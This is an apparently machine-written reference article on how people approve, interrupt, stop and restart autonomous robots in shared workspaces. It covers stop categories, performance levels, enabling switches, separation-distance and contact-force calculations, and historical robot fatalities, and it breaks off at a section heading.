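# Human override, approval and stopping of autonomous robots that work near people

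## Robots among people and the ways a person can intervene

An autonomous robot is controlled by its own software, with no person steering it. Human override is any act by which a person changes, pauses, stops or replaces what such a robot is doing. It is most needed in a shared workspace, where a person and a moving robot can be present at the same time without a fence between them. Factory arms, mobile robots and humanoids can work in such spaces, and some now follow plans from large AI models. Machine-safety engineers have worked on guards and stop buttons for decades. More recently, researchers on AI agents have added ways for a person to accept or refuse an action before the robot starts it.

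### From fenced machines to shared workspaces

The first known death caused by a robot happened in January 1979 at Ford's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. Robert Williams, aged 25, was one of three operators of a parts-retrieval system in which one-ton vehicles with mechanical arms moved castings in and out of tall storage racks. According to the family's lawyers, the system was malfunctioning and running too slowly that day, so someone asked Williams to climb into the rack and get parts by hand. Kiska (1983), in *Robot Firm Liable in Death*, reported that the robot went on working silently, that a protruding piece of its arm hit Williams in the head, and that it then kept running for about 30 minutes before anyone found the body. (Accounts differ on details. Newspapers date the death to 25 January, while Judge Sullivan of the Michigan Court of Appeals gives the 26th and has Williams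 entering the racks to investigate a malfunction.)

In 1983 a jury ordered the manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries, to pay the family $10 million. The family's lawyers had argued that the robot should have carried devices to warn workers that it was running. Litton later settled and tried to recover the money from Ford. It argued, among other things, that Ford had let Williams into the rack without engaging the lockout, which shuts the machine down. In *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, Levin (1989) wrote for the Michigan Supreme Court that Litton could not recover the money through implied indemnity. If Litton had its facts right, the plant had a way to stop the machine. However, nothing automatically cut power to the arm when a person was standing in the rack.

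Opening an interlocked gate in a robot's safety fence cuts the robot's power, which protects people who enter through the gate. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) recounts two deaths in which the worker went around this kind of barrier. In Japan in 1981, Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker, climbed over a fence that would have disconnected the robot if he had unhooked it. His colleagues did not know how to use the controls or that opening the fence would turn the robot off, so they could only watch until someone managed to power it down. In the United States in 1984, an operator who had taken a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier crossed a safety rail to clear scrap metal from the floor, and the back end of the robot crushed him.

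Fences rule out the jobs companies now most want robots to do, such as handing over parts or carrying goods down an aisle where people walk. Standards bodies have written rules for arms that work beside people and for driverless industrial trucks, but standards for humanoids are less developed. Agility, Figure and Apptronik have humanoids in industrial pilots, yet Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, found no dedicated standard for how a balancing robot should carry out a stop. Without a fence, sensors and software have to protect people, and anyone in the robot's space needs a way to intervene when those safeguards fail.

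### Three layers of control

A mobile robot with one arm might be told to fetch a part from a workshop bench where a person is assembling something. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task much like this one. The supervising software lets the robot drive over and locate the object without changes, but lowers the force and speed of the grasp because people share the space. When a person moves close to the robot, the software pauses it and requests a human decision. The robot resumes after clearance.

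A robot turns an instruction into arm movement through three layers of control. The top layer is the planner, often a language model or a model that handles both images and text. It breaks "fetch the part" into steps: drive to the bench, find the part, grasp it, carry it back. The planner runs slowly. *ROSA* (2026), which describes a system for running robot models in factories, gives its rate as once every several or tens of calls to the model that generates motion. This is the layer a person can control with words, by changing the instruction or by reading the next proposed step and refusing it if needed.

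The motion layer turns each step into movement. It may be an engineered controller or a learned policy, such as a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot motion. A learned policy usually runs above a simple feedback controller, which compares measured joint positions with the desired ones and corrects the difference. Update rates vary a lot by robot. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot hand whose planning software chose actions 10 times a second while a position controller beneath it ran 1,000 times a second, and a walking robot whose policy issued joint targets 100 times a second. A person cannot approve joint targets that arrive every 10 milliseconds, and can do little more than limit this layer in advance, halt it, or replace it by taking over.

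Learned policies bring a further complication. According to *VLPSA* (2026), a paper on collision avoidance for such policies, vision-language-action models produce actions in chunks, at a lower rate than the robot's control loop needs. The robot therefore works through a short queue of movements that all rest on the same camera image. Gao and colleagues write the age of that image when the robot executes action *j* in the queue as

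$$A_j = A_0 + j\,\Delta t$$

where $A_0$ is its age at the first action and $\Delta t$ is the time between actions. With actions 50 milliseconds apart, the movement at *j* = 10 rests on an image half a second older than it was when the queue started. The person at the bench can easily have put a hand on the part by then. Fast local sensing can correct for some of this, though only within whatever authority the designer gave the lower controller.

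The safety controller is a separate, much simpler computer. It takes inputs from devices such as emergency-stop buttons and light curtains (rows of light beams that detect anything crossing them), and its main output is a signal to stop. Ding and colleagues at Siemens built one for a small humanoid that carried cubes in a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres. Its program cycle took 15 to 40 milliseconds, slower than many motion controllers. Their figures for sensing, logic and wireless transmission add up to roughly 65 to 120 milliseconds in normal running before the robot began to halt. Most of the delay came from the mechanical stop itself, which took another 0.3 to 1.0 seconds.

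A person can trigger the safety controller by pressing a button or breaking a beam, regardless of what the robot is planning to do. The safety layer exists for this independence, because a planner that has misread the scene should not also decide whether to stop. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey, includes supervision by independently certified controllers among its proposed criteria for industrial readiness. The last step of a stop can still depend on components without a safety rating. In the Siemens cell, the stop demand had to pass through two of these, the humanoid's ordinary onboard computer and its balancing software.

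### Override, approval and stop

Approval and stopping are two kinds of override. In an approval, an authorised person accepts a proposed action before the robot begins it. The place in the software where the proposal waits is called an approval gate. A stop acts on motion already under way. A person triggers an emergency stop by hand to avert or reduce harm, while a safety device triggers a protective stop, for instance because someone has walked too close. Engineers also sort stops into three categories by whether and when drive power goes off. A takeover transfers direct control from the robot's autonomy to a person, who may be on site or remote.

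In industry, "override" can also mean switching off a safeguard, which is close to the opposite of overriding the robot. The two call for different permissions. One criterion in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* is that only recognised operators, whose identity the interface has verified, may control safety overrides or cause safety-critical actions. This makes sense for approving actions, restarting the robot and disabling safeguards, but it would be a bad rule for a stop button, because whoever is nearest has to be able to press it.

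### Five forms of human authority

Qin and colleagues name five modes of human authority over a robot and treat them as settings that a site can choose according to its policy. The modes differ mainly in when the person intervenes, which determines what each mode can prevent.

| Form of authority | When the person acts | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Approval required | Before the action starts | Harm from a mistaken approval, or from changes after it |
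| Approval on escalation | When the software refers a high-risk case to a person | Harm in cases the software does not refer |
| Interrupt | At any time while the robot is acting | Harm done before the person reacts and the robot comes to rest |
| Takeover | During the action, or after a pause | Harm before the transfer is complete, or from the person's own steering |
| Review afterwards | After the action has ended | Any harm in the action under review |

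A person's approval can become outdated before the robot acts. For example, someone at a bench might approve the step "grasp the part at the left edge", turn away for a tool, and then lean back over that edge. The approval was sound when given, but it assumed nobody would be leaning there. Designers can reduce this risk by tying each approval to one exact action, robot, state and time. Qin and colleagues concede a more basic problem, which is that an approval gate needs separate, named steps to hold back. A policy that maps camera images directly to continuous motion has no such steps. They suggest a mixed design in which a planner issues discrete requests and learned policies carry them out. A person can then approve the grasp as a whole, but not the path the arm takes to reach the part.

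With approval on escalation, people don't have to confirm every harmless movement, but software decides which movements to flag, and a person never hears about the ones it misses. In a simulation by Qin and colleagues, the monitoring software detected only 24.2 percent of the events in which a person came too close, mainly because it was set to ignore the proximity signal unless the robot's current profile marked the space as shared with people. The figure is weak evidence of how well real proximity sensors work, but it shows how one wrong setting could leave the person at the bench without the protection that everyone assumes is there.

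The main advantage of interruption is that nobody has to predict what will go wrong. However, somebody must be watching, understand what is happening and be able to reach a control. If the arm moves at half a metre per second and the person takes one second to notice and press the button, the arm travels half a metre before the robot begins to stop. The Ford case is a more extreme example of the same weakness, because nobody knew there was a reason to stop the machine and it ran for half an hour. Qin and colleagues also distinguish a pause, which preserves the state of the task, from a stop, which ends the session. A person who only wants the robot to wait while they move a hand will usually want a pause.

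Takeover goes further because the person now controls the robot's motion. It is useful when stopping would not solve the problem, such as when an arm has wedged a part against a fixture and has to back out along a particular path. The person takes control of the robot in its current state, including its speed and its grip on the part. Takeover replaces the planner and the learned policy, but the safety controller can stay active, and a careful builder would keep it on.

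Review afterwards protects only later runs, and it requires a record of what the robot's software proposed, what the rules allowed, what the sensors registered and who intervened. A workshop could sensibly combine several modes, with approval for the grasp, a stop button within reach throughout, and a review of the log at the end of the day. The simulation does not show how well people perform in any of these roles, because Qin and colleagues generated the human approvals at random.

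### Safety functions, safe states and actions that cannot be undone

A safety function is a function whose failure would raise the risk to people, so its builder has to show how reliable it is. In Ding and colleagues' example, the robot must come to a stable, balanced standstill if anything crosses the open side of the cell or anyone presses the emergency stop, and it must not move again until an operator has acknowledged a manual reset. Their robot also had an onboard laser sensor that made it stop for obstacles, which may well prevent collisions. They left the sensor out of the safety case, and it does not count as a safety function, because nobody had established how often it fails or whether it is independent of the rest.

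The required reliability can be very high. Engineers assign each safety function a performance level from *a* to *e*, based on how rarely it may fail dangerously. For a conventional emergency-stop circuit that cuts power, Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens reference design at level *e*, the highest, with 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 136 million hours of operation. They do not claim a comparable figure for the complete humanoid system.

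The safe state is the condition that a safety function brings the machine into. For most machinery this is "power off", because a conventional arm or a wheeled cart comes to rest and stays there without needing energy or software. A walking humanoid falls over if it loses power, so its safe state is a balanced stand that lasts only while its control software keeps working. The fetch robot has wheels and will not topple so easily, but standing still can still be harmful. If its arm has pressed the person's hand against the bench, freezing the arm leaves the hand trapped.

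A robot cannot undo a dropped part or a bruised hand the way software can often cancel a pending transaction or restore a deleted file. Gao and colleagues point out that a failed attempt may damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue its original plan. For a robot, rollback is a new action meant to restore an acceptable state, and it can also fail. In the simulation by Qin and colleagues, rollback succeeded 54.1 percent of the time, partly because some of the robot's skills had no reverse, and even the reversible ones succeeded in only 88 to 92 percent of attempts.

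Rollback also happens near the same people. In Qin and colleagues' example, the reverse of a grasping skill is "release and retract." That may be fine when the robot is holding the part just above an empty bench, but releasing it over the person's hands is dangerous, and returning it to its original spot means reaching across the bench again.

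## How a robot is stopped and restarted

A robot takes time to stop after someone presses the stop button, because the signal passes through an input circuit, safety logic, motor drives and brakes. How builders arrange the last steps affects how fast the robot stops, how much its parts wear, and what happens to anything it is holding. Restarting also needs care, because the person who restarts the robot may not see everyone within its reach.

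### From the button to a standstill

An emergency-stop button normally sits in a closed circuit. Pressing the button breaks the circuit, so a cut cable has the same effect as a press. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's public accident insurers, explains in a guide to industrial robots that unplugging a teach pendant (the handheld unit for programming a robot) would halt a whole installation, because the pendant has its own stop button. Plants that move pendants between robots therefore add a button for a temporary bypass. DGUV recommends a time limit on the bypass, in case the button sticks or someone jams it down for convenience.

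Two separate channels usually carry the signal through the safety logic, and either can demand a stop. The logic also compares the channels, which lets it detect many faults in one while the other still works. Engineers call this a category 3 architecture, and Universal Robots' *Glossary*, from a maker of robot arms, gives its main property as the ability to keep the safety function through any single fault. (This numbering has nothing to do with the stop categories below.)

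The logic then acts on the motor drives. A function called safe torque off stops a drive from producing torque while its supply voltage stays on. The motor coasts, and according to Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, the function is meant to prevent an unintended start, not to stop a motor. On a robot arm, mechanical brakes in the joints have to stop the arm and keep it from sinking under its own weight.

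Removing torque and applying the brakes at once can stop an arm quickly, but DGUV warns that this wears the brakes, making the system less safe over time. The alternative is to slow the arm with its own motors and remove power once it stops. This is gentler, but the drive electronics used to slow the arm are normally unsuitable for safety functions. If they failed while slowing it, the arm could run down uncontrolled or speed up. DGUV considers this unlikely and assumes that faults in the electronics would show up earlier, during ordinary production.

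The safety logic still needs a timer that removes power after a set interval, whether or not the drive has slowed the arm. With a timer alone, an arm that failed to slow from 1 metre per second would travel half a metre before a half-second timer expired. Newer controllers also monitor the deceleration, so they can detect a failure to slow before the timer expires.

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, has three stop categories for these arrangements.

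| Stop category | Drive power | Motion of the robot | Usable as an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off immediately | Uncontrolled; the arm may leave its programmed path as each joint brakes | Yes |
| 1 | Stays on until standstill, then goes off | Controlled slowing | Yes |
| 2 | Stays on | Controlled slowing, then a powered standstill | No |

The emergency-stop clause that the motor manufacturer JVL reproduces in a manual requires the emergency stop to override every other function in every operating mode. The choice between stop categories 0 and 1 depends on the machine's risk assessment. Category 2 leaves the motors powered, so a later control fault could set the arm moving again.

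In a category 1 stop, Universal Robots' arms continue along the programmed path while they slow down. This is useful if someone has already checked that the path is clear. But DGUV notes that manufacturers may instead make the robot brake as hard as the motor current allows, so a buyer can't assume every category 1 stop follows the path.

### Emergency, protective and normal stops

The stop category describes how a machine stops, but not why. ISO 10218-1 (ISO, 2025), the safety standard for industrial robots, has separate clauses for emergency, protective and normal stops. ISO 13850 gives the design principles for emergency stops. DGUV's guide, written for the previous edition of ISO 10218-1, calls for separate inputs for emergency and protective stops. The company rules in Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* also call for both types of stop, with the emergency stop independent of the protective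 one.

A protective stop may use category 2, which leaves the power on, if the safety system monitors the standstill. OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, says that leaving the power on lets a robot resume sooner and reduces wear on its hardware. An arm that halts whenever a person reaches into its space may stop hundreds of times a shift, so these advantages add up.

Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function*, a page from a robot manual, tells users to treat the emergency stop as a complementary measure, not a safeguard. A safeguard has to work even when nobody notices the danger and presses a button.

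The normal stop is for ordinary events such as the end of a shift. It became a safety function in the 2025 standards. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, this change is meant to ensure that the robot stops safely, for example without letting go of its load, and to give workers less reason to misuse the emergency stop. Omron's manual for a collaborative arm similarly advises users to press an ordinary stop button during normal operation and keep the emergency stop for critical conditions.

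A robot with a language-model planner may also accept the word "stop" as an instruction. Unless the builder has connected that instruction to the safety controller, only the planning software handles it, and it can fail whenever that software fails. Anyone who works near such a robot needs to know that saying "stop" may be much less reliable than pressing the button.

### How often a stop function may fail

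Performance levels put numbers on that reliability. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, assigns each level a band for the average rate of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it could prevent the safety function from working when someone needs it. For a fleet, the expected number of such failures in a year is

$$E = N \times H \times \lambda$$

where $N$ is the number of robots, $H$ is the hours each one runs in a year, and $\lambda$ is the failure rate per hour. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each run 4,000 hours a year (roughly two shifts on 250 days) accumulates 4 million robot-hours.

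| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Expected per year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 40 to 400 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 12 to 40 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 to 12 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.4 to 4 |
| e | Below 10⁻⁷ | Below 0.4 |

The operator of this fleet should expect between 0.4 and 4 failures a year for each safety function at level *d*. Doosan's published failure rate for the protective stop of one arm is 3.92 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about 1.6 failures a year across the fleet. The rate for its emergency stop is 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or about one failure in nine years across the fleet.

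A failure can lead to injury only if someone needs the function while it is broken, so these rates don't predict injuries. Regular tests make that situation less likely by finding hidden faults. The rates come from calculations and component tests, and they don't cover a button in the wrong place or a scanner with the wrong settings. One bad setting copied to all 1,000 robots could easily matter more than the random failures in the table.

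The previous robot standards required level *d* for safety functions in general. According to IBF Solutions, ISO 10218-2:2025, which covers complete robot applications, now has default levels for individual functions: *d* for protective stops, enabling switches and reduced speed, but only *c* for emergency stops. A designer can depart from these after a more comprehensive risk assessment. (IBF Solutions describes the annex with the defaults as informative, but ISO (2025) marks the annex on safety function performance as normative in the contents list.)

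A lower default level for the emergency stop makes sense if other safeguards provide most of the protection and people rarely need the button, even though it is the control workers know best. That reasoning is weaker for a new kind of robot whose automatic protection has little track record, and a cautious builder might well choose a higher level for its emergency stop. Doosan's emergency stop already reaches level *e*.

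### Enabling switches and restarting

Programming often requires a person to stand next to a powered arm while the usual safeguards are open. The robot may then move at no more than 250 millimetres per second, and only while the person holds an enabling switch, usually on the teach pendant. The switch is off when released, on when held in its middle position, and off again when squeezed all the way, so the robot stops whether a startled person lets go or clenches their hand.

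If the person relaxes their grip after a hard squeeze, the enabling switch passes through the middle position again, but DGUV says this must not re-enable the robot. The switch also must not start motion by itself. Motion requires a second control, such as a button that the person holds down to move an axis. This second control does not need fail-safe electronics, so a fault in it could let the arm move as soon as someone presses the enabling switch. DGUV advises employers to mention this in training. It also assumes that only the programmer is in the hazard zone. Anyone else there needs extra protection, such as their own enabling switch.

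ISO 10218-1 includes a related rule, single point of control, among its safety functions. While a person controls the robot through the pendant, nobody at another control station should be able to start it. For a robot with an AI planner, the same principle means locking out motion commands from the planner and from remote operators. Stop buttons at every station should keep working.

After an emergency stop, someone has to unlock the button, usually by twisting or pulling it. DGUV says that unlocking the button must not restart the robot, and that starting requires a separate control. The person who unlocks it may know that their own problem is over but not that a colleague is still reaching into the machine. Many safety controllers also accept a reset only when the operator releases the reset button, so a jammed reset button can't keep resetting the system.

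Omron's *Let's Get Practical* says that start and reset controls should be placed where the operator has an unobstructed view of the protected space and can make sure that nobody is inside. Blind spots make this harder when the restart is remote. A camera may help, but it can't show a person crouching behind a pallet. Automation World's *Autonomy Demands Safety* describes a product from the switch maker IDEC that addresses this problem by requiring a manual reset before the machine can run again.

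Protective stops can have looser restart rules. OSHA describes systems that resume automatically once their sensors confirm that nobody is in the space. It also describes an accident in which a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor gave the signal to resume while the worker was still in the space, and the robot struck the worker. Automatic resumption is safe only if the sensors cover every place where a person could be, including where people stand to maintain the sensors.

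### When stopping causes harm

When a robot arm has trapped someone's hand, a stop only prevents the force from rising further. Rescuers may need to move the robot without drive power, and both parts of ISO 10218 have clauses on this. They have to know the method beforehand, and they may need to support a heavy arm before releasing a brake. An automatic retreat might be quicker, but it could drag the hand against another surface.

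A stop can also make a robot drop its load. Grippers often run on compressed air or suction, and some let go if the stop cuts that supply. To avoid this, designers can use a gripper that a spring closes when power is lost, or supply the gripper separately from the arm. Hard braking also puts extra force on the grip. If an arm slows from 1 metre per second to zero in a tenth of a second, the gripper has to resist an average extra force slightly greater than the weight of the load.

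Spilled liquid shows how far a stop can depend on the task. Hynninen and Kyrki (2026), in *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, developed a method for stopping an arm quickly while it carries an open container. They model the liquid as a pendulum that swings when the container accelerates. Software repeatedly plans a stop for the next two seconds in 40 steps, choosing accelerations that minimise

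$$\sum_{k=1}^{40}\left(\|v_k\|^2 + 0.1\,\|j_k\|^2 + 1000\,\delta_k\right)$$

Here $v_k$ is the container's velocity, including rotation, $j_k$ is the change in acceleration from one step to the next, and $\delta_k$ is the amount by which the liquid's tilt exceeds the limit. The large factor on $\delta_k$ heavily penalizes spilling but does not strictly forbid it. The software updates the plan 20 times a second, so a recent plan is ready when someone triggers a stop.

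Hynninen and Kyrki tested the method on a seven-joint arm carrying water in a cylinder 80 millimetres wide, with a tilt limit of 5 degrees. They compared it with a version that smoothed the braking but ignored the liquid. At one point in the motion, with the container moving at about 0.49 metres per second, their method stopped the arm in 0.98 to 1.02 seconds and the water tilted by 5.0 to 5.9 degrees. The simpler version took 0.66 to 0.72 seconds, but the water tilted by 21.3 to 26.4 degrees. In a container of this width, a tilt of 5 degrees raises the water at the wall by about 3.5 millimetres, and a tilt of 26.4 degrees raises it by about 20 millimetres.

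With steady braking from that speed, the arm would travel roughly 7 centimetres further in the extra 0.3 seconds, which matters if a person is in the way. Avoiding a spill does not always take longer, though. At a second point in the motion, both versions took about 0.7 seconds, and the new method still kept the tilt to between 5.0 and 6.2 degrees, compared with 8.3 to 9.6 for the other.

The method has an important limitation in a shared workspace: it treats every direction of motion as equally hazardous and assumes that the arm can move anywhere while stopping. The best motion for the water could therefore bring the container closer to someone standing on one side. The method also needs a fairly good model of the liquid. When Hynninen and Kyrki deliberately made the pendulum 50 percent too long, the tilt rose to 7.7 degrees. A builder could use this braking as the controlled part of a category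 1 stop, with an independent timer to remove power, but the safety distance would have to allow for the slowest stop.

Wireless stop buttons have a different weakness, because their radio link can fail. The button therefore usually sends a signal many times a second, and the robot stops if the signal is missing for too long, as it would if a wired button's cable were cut. But if a person presses the button just as the link fails, the robot keeps moving until the waiting time runs out. At 1 metre per second, a wait of half a second adds half a metre to the stopping distance. A shorter wait reduces this distance but causes more needless stops, each of which could make the robot drop a load or spill a drink.

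People also need to know whether the emergency stop button they are holding works. DGUV requires a fully effective red-and-yellow emergency stop even on wireless pendants, and it tells sites to store inactive plug-in pendants so that nobody presses a disconnected button by mistake. A wireless button that is out of range or has a flat battery poses the same risk.

### A planned exit for each part of a task

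In all of these cases, the best way to stop depends on what the robot is doing. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, proposes that automation teams define approved exit states for autonomous robots, meaning conditions that a robot should move into when it loses its authorisation partway through an action. A supervisor might cancel a delivery, for instance, or a permission might expire while the arm is lifting a part. Nothing has broken and nobody is in danger, so the robot has time for something better than an immediate halt. For the robot that fetches parts from a workshop bench, an engineer might write a plan like this:

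| What the robot is doing | Possible exit |
|---|---|
| Driving with an empty gripper | Stop at the next place where it does not block an aisle |
| Reaching for the part | Stop, then withdraw if the path is clear |
| Holding the part above a person's hands | Keep the grip, stay still and call for help |
| Pressing the part into a fixture | Reduce the pressing force, then hold position |
| Carrying an open container | Slow within the tilt limit, then set it down in an approved place |

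Some plants already have part of this. Gill-Lakhowal points to PackML and ISA-88, standards for organising the states of packaging machines and batch processes, and to the fail positions of equipment such as valves. He recommends checking whether these exits cover every action, because their designers may have planned for faults but not for the withdrawal of permission, which can happen even when the action is safe.

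The exit is itself a movement, so someone has to approve it in advance. Otherwise the robot would have to choose between stopping in a bad position and acting without authority. Gill-Lakhowal wants teams to record who approved the exit, what authority the robot had throughout the action, and how quickly a withdrawal of that authority reaches the motors. An emergency stop still takes priority over the exit plan, as does a protective stop if someone enters the robot's path.

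He also suggests withdrawing authorisation at random points and comparing the robot's behaviour with the plan. This is a good way to find states that the designers forgot, but it can easily miss short ones. Suppose a risky handover lasts 0.2 seconds in a 40-second task. One random withdrawal has a 0.5 percent chance of falling within it, and a team would need about 600 trials for a 95 percent chance of testing it at least once. Teams should therefore also time some withdrawals for when the robot makes contact, changes its grip or passes an object to someone.

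### Resuming an interrupted task

After a reset, the robot is allowed to move again, but its old plan may no longer fit the situation. During the stop, a person might have pushed the arm aside to free their hand, moved the part, or taken it out of the gripper. The length of the stop doesn't reliably show whether the plan still fits, since someone can move a part in a second.

The robot's software should first establish where the arm is and what the gripper is holding. A category 0 stop may have taken the arm off its path, so continuing to the next planned position could produce a movement that nobody has checked. Gao and colleagues point out that a gripper can be closed without having a secure grasp, and they recommend recording an attempted grasp separately from a confirmed one. Otherwise, a robot that resumes with "part grasped" in its memory could move an empty gripper to the fixture and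 continue the assembly.

The robot next needs new camera images and position estimates for the objects and people around it, because a target from before the stop may be out of date. It should also discard any movements queued before the stop, because a person may still be pulling their hand away when the robot restarts.

With this information, the software can work out whether the remaining steps still make sense. If so, the robot can calculate a new path and continue from the current step. If not, for example because the part is on the floor, the robot needs a new plan or a person's help. If a person approved the original action, they should also approve any new plan before the robot moves.

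Doosan's arms have a much simpler way to resume after a protective stop. If the nudge function is on and the tool is inside a designated collaborative zone, a person can restart work by nudging the arm. This is convenient when the same person is working beside the robot and can see that nothing has changed. But a nudge shows only that somebody pushed the arm, so a site that uses this function should check whether an accidental bump would also restart the robot.

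## Slowing and stopping automatically when a person comes near

A protective stop prevents a collision only if it begins early enough, which depends on how fast the person and the robot are moving and how long the robot takes to stop. Engineers have two main methods when there is no fence. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops so that it can always halt before reaching a person. In power and force limiting, the robot may touch someone, but limits on its speed, force and pressure keep the contact below set thresholds. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for collaborative robots, covers both.

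### How much distance a robot needs

The protective separation distance is the smallest permissible gap between a person and any hazardous moving part of the robot. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, give the formula as

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Here $S_h$ is how far the person travels while the system reacts and the robot stops, $S_r$ is how far the robot travels during the reaction time, and $S_s$ is its stopping distance. $C$ allows for how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

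A robot that brakes steadily moves at half its starting speed on average while braking. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* and *Safe physical HRI* (2019) both use this simplification. With speeds $v_h$ and $v_r$, reaction time $t_r$ and stopping time $t_s$, the formula becomes

$$S_p = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + \tfrac{1}{2}v_r t_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

The table applies the formula to two robots. The calculations assume that a person walks towards each robot at 1.6 metres per second and that the last three terms add up to 0.3 metres.

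| | Robot at 1.0 m/s, 0.1 s to react, 0.3 s to stop | Robot at 0.25 m/s, 0.1 s to react, 0.1 s to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 0.64 m | 0.32 m |
| Robot's travel while reacting | 0.10 m | 0.025 m |
| Robot's stopping distance | 0.15 m | 0.0125 m |
| Allowances | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Total | about 1.2 m | about 0.66 m |

In the first case, the person's walking accounts for more than half of the distance. The slower robot needs 0.53 metres less, 0.32 metres of which is because the person has less time to walk. Another tenth of a second of reaction time would add 0.26 metres in the first case.

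The walking speed is a convention that *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) attributes to ISO 13855, a standard on where to place safeguards. According to Bricher and Müller, ISO/TS 15066 uses 1.6 metres per second when the person is more than half a metre away and 2.0 when they are closer, unless the system measures the person's actual speed. Someone running at 3 metres per second would need a gap of about 1.75 metres in the first case, so a site where people hurry past the robot should not rely on the standard figure.

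The point from which the distance is measured also matters. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* calculates a distance of about 0.8 metres for a small arm moving at 0.5 metres per second, but measures it from the robot's base. If the arm reaches half a metre towards a person at that distance, the gripper is only 0.3 metres from them. Bricher and Müller instead enclose the whole robot in a virtual box and measure from the box's nearest face.

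A robot can also use the formula in reverse and choose its speed from the current distance, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) does. For a distance $S$, a braking deceleration $a$ and allowances $C$ (here including the position errors), the highest safe speed is

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (a\,t_r)^2 + 2a(S - C)} - a\,t_r - v_h$$

The faster robot in the table brakes at 3.3 metres per second squared. It could keep its full speed until the person was 1.2 metres away, but would have to slow to about 0.5 metres per second at 0.8 metres and stop at roughly half a metre. These distances are workable for a robot that people walk past, but a robot sharing a bench with someone would hardly ever move.

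### Turning a force limit into a speed limit

Power and force limiting lets the robot keep working at that bench. ISO/TS 15066 lists the maximum force and pressure allowed on different parts of the body. For most parts, the limits for a brief impact are twice those for a lasting press, but the limits for the forehead and face are not raised. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 adopted these limits unchanged.

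The pressure limits come from a study at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. The force limits for blunt contact have a weaker basis. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, describe them as preliminary estimates from a literature survey.

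A robot's controller needs a speed limit, because by the time it measures a force it has already hit someone. Engineers therefore model the collision as two masses with a spring between them. One mass, $m_R$, represents the robot and the other, $m_H$, the part of the body it hits. The spring, with stiffness $k$, represents the soft tissue. After first contact, the spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. The force $F$ is highest at that moment, and the energy in the spring equals the kinetic energy that the two masses have lost:

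$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2 = \frac{F^2}{2k}, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R\,m_H}{m_R + m_H}$$

Solving for the speed at which the force just reaches its limit gives

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

ISO/TS 15066 calculates a robot's effective mass by adding its load to half the mass of its moving parts. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, put this mass at 5.54 kilograms for a Franka Emika arm. For a hand, they give table values of 0.6 kilograms for mass, 75 newtons per millimetre for stiffness and 280 newtons for the force limit in brief contact. The reduced mass $\mu$ of the hand and arm is then 0.54 kilograms, so the arm may hit the hand at up to 280 / √(0.54 × 75,000), or about 1.39 metres per second. At that speed, the tissue compresses by up to 3.7 millimetres.

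This assumes that the hand can move away. If the hand is against a bench or fixture, it cannot recoil, so $m_H$ is effectively infinite and $\mu$ equals the robot's full 5.54 kilograms.

| Contact with the hand | $\mu$ | Force limit | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to move, brief contact | 0.54 kg | 280 N | 1.39 m/s |
| Trapped, brief contact | 5.54 kg | 280 N | 0.43 m/s |
| Trapped, lasting press | 5.54 kg | 140 N | 0.22 m/s |

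The designer's assumption about trapping therefore changes the permitted speed by a factor of three to six. Sharp or narrow tools can lower that speed further, because they concentrate the same force on a smaller area and may reach the pressure limit before the force limit. When pressure is the limiting factor, halving the contact area halves the permitted speed.

If a robot cannot detect which part of the body it might hit, its speed has to be limited as if it might hit the face. For a Franka arm, Zanella and colleagues calculate a limit of about 0.15 metres per second if the head can move and 0.10 if it is trapped. They estimate that the arm might move more than ten times as fast if the system could detect that the arm could only hit a less sensitive part of the body and could not trap it.

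### Disputes over the contact limits

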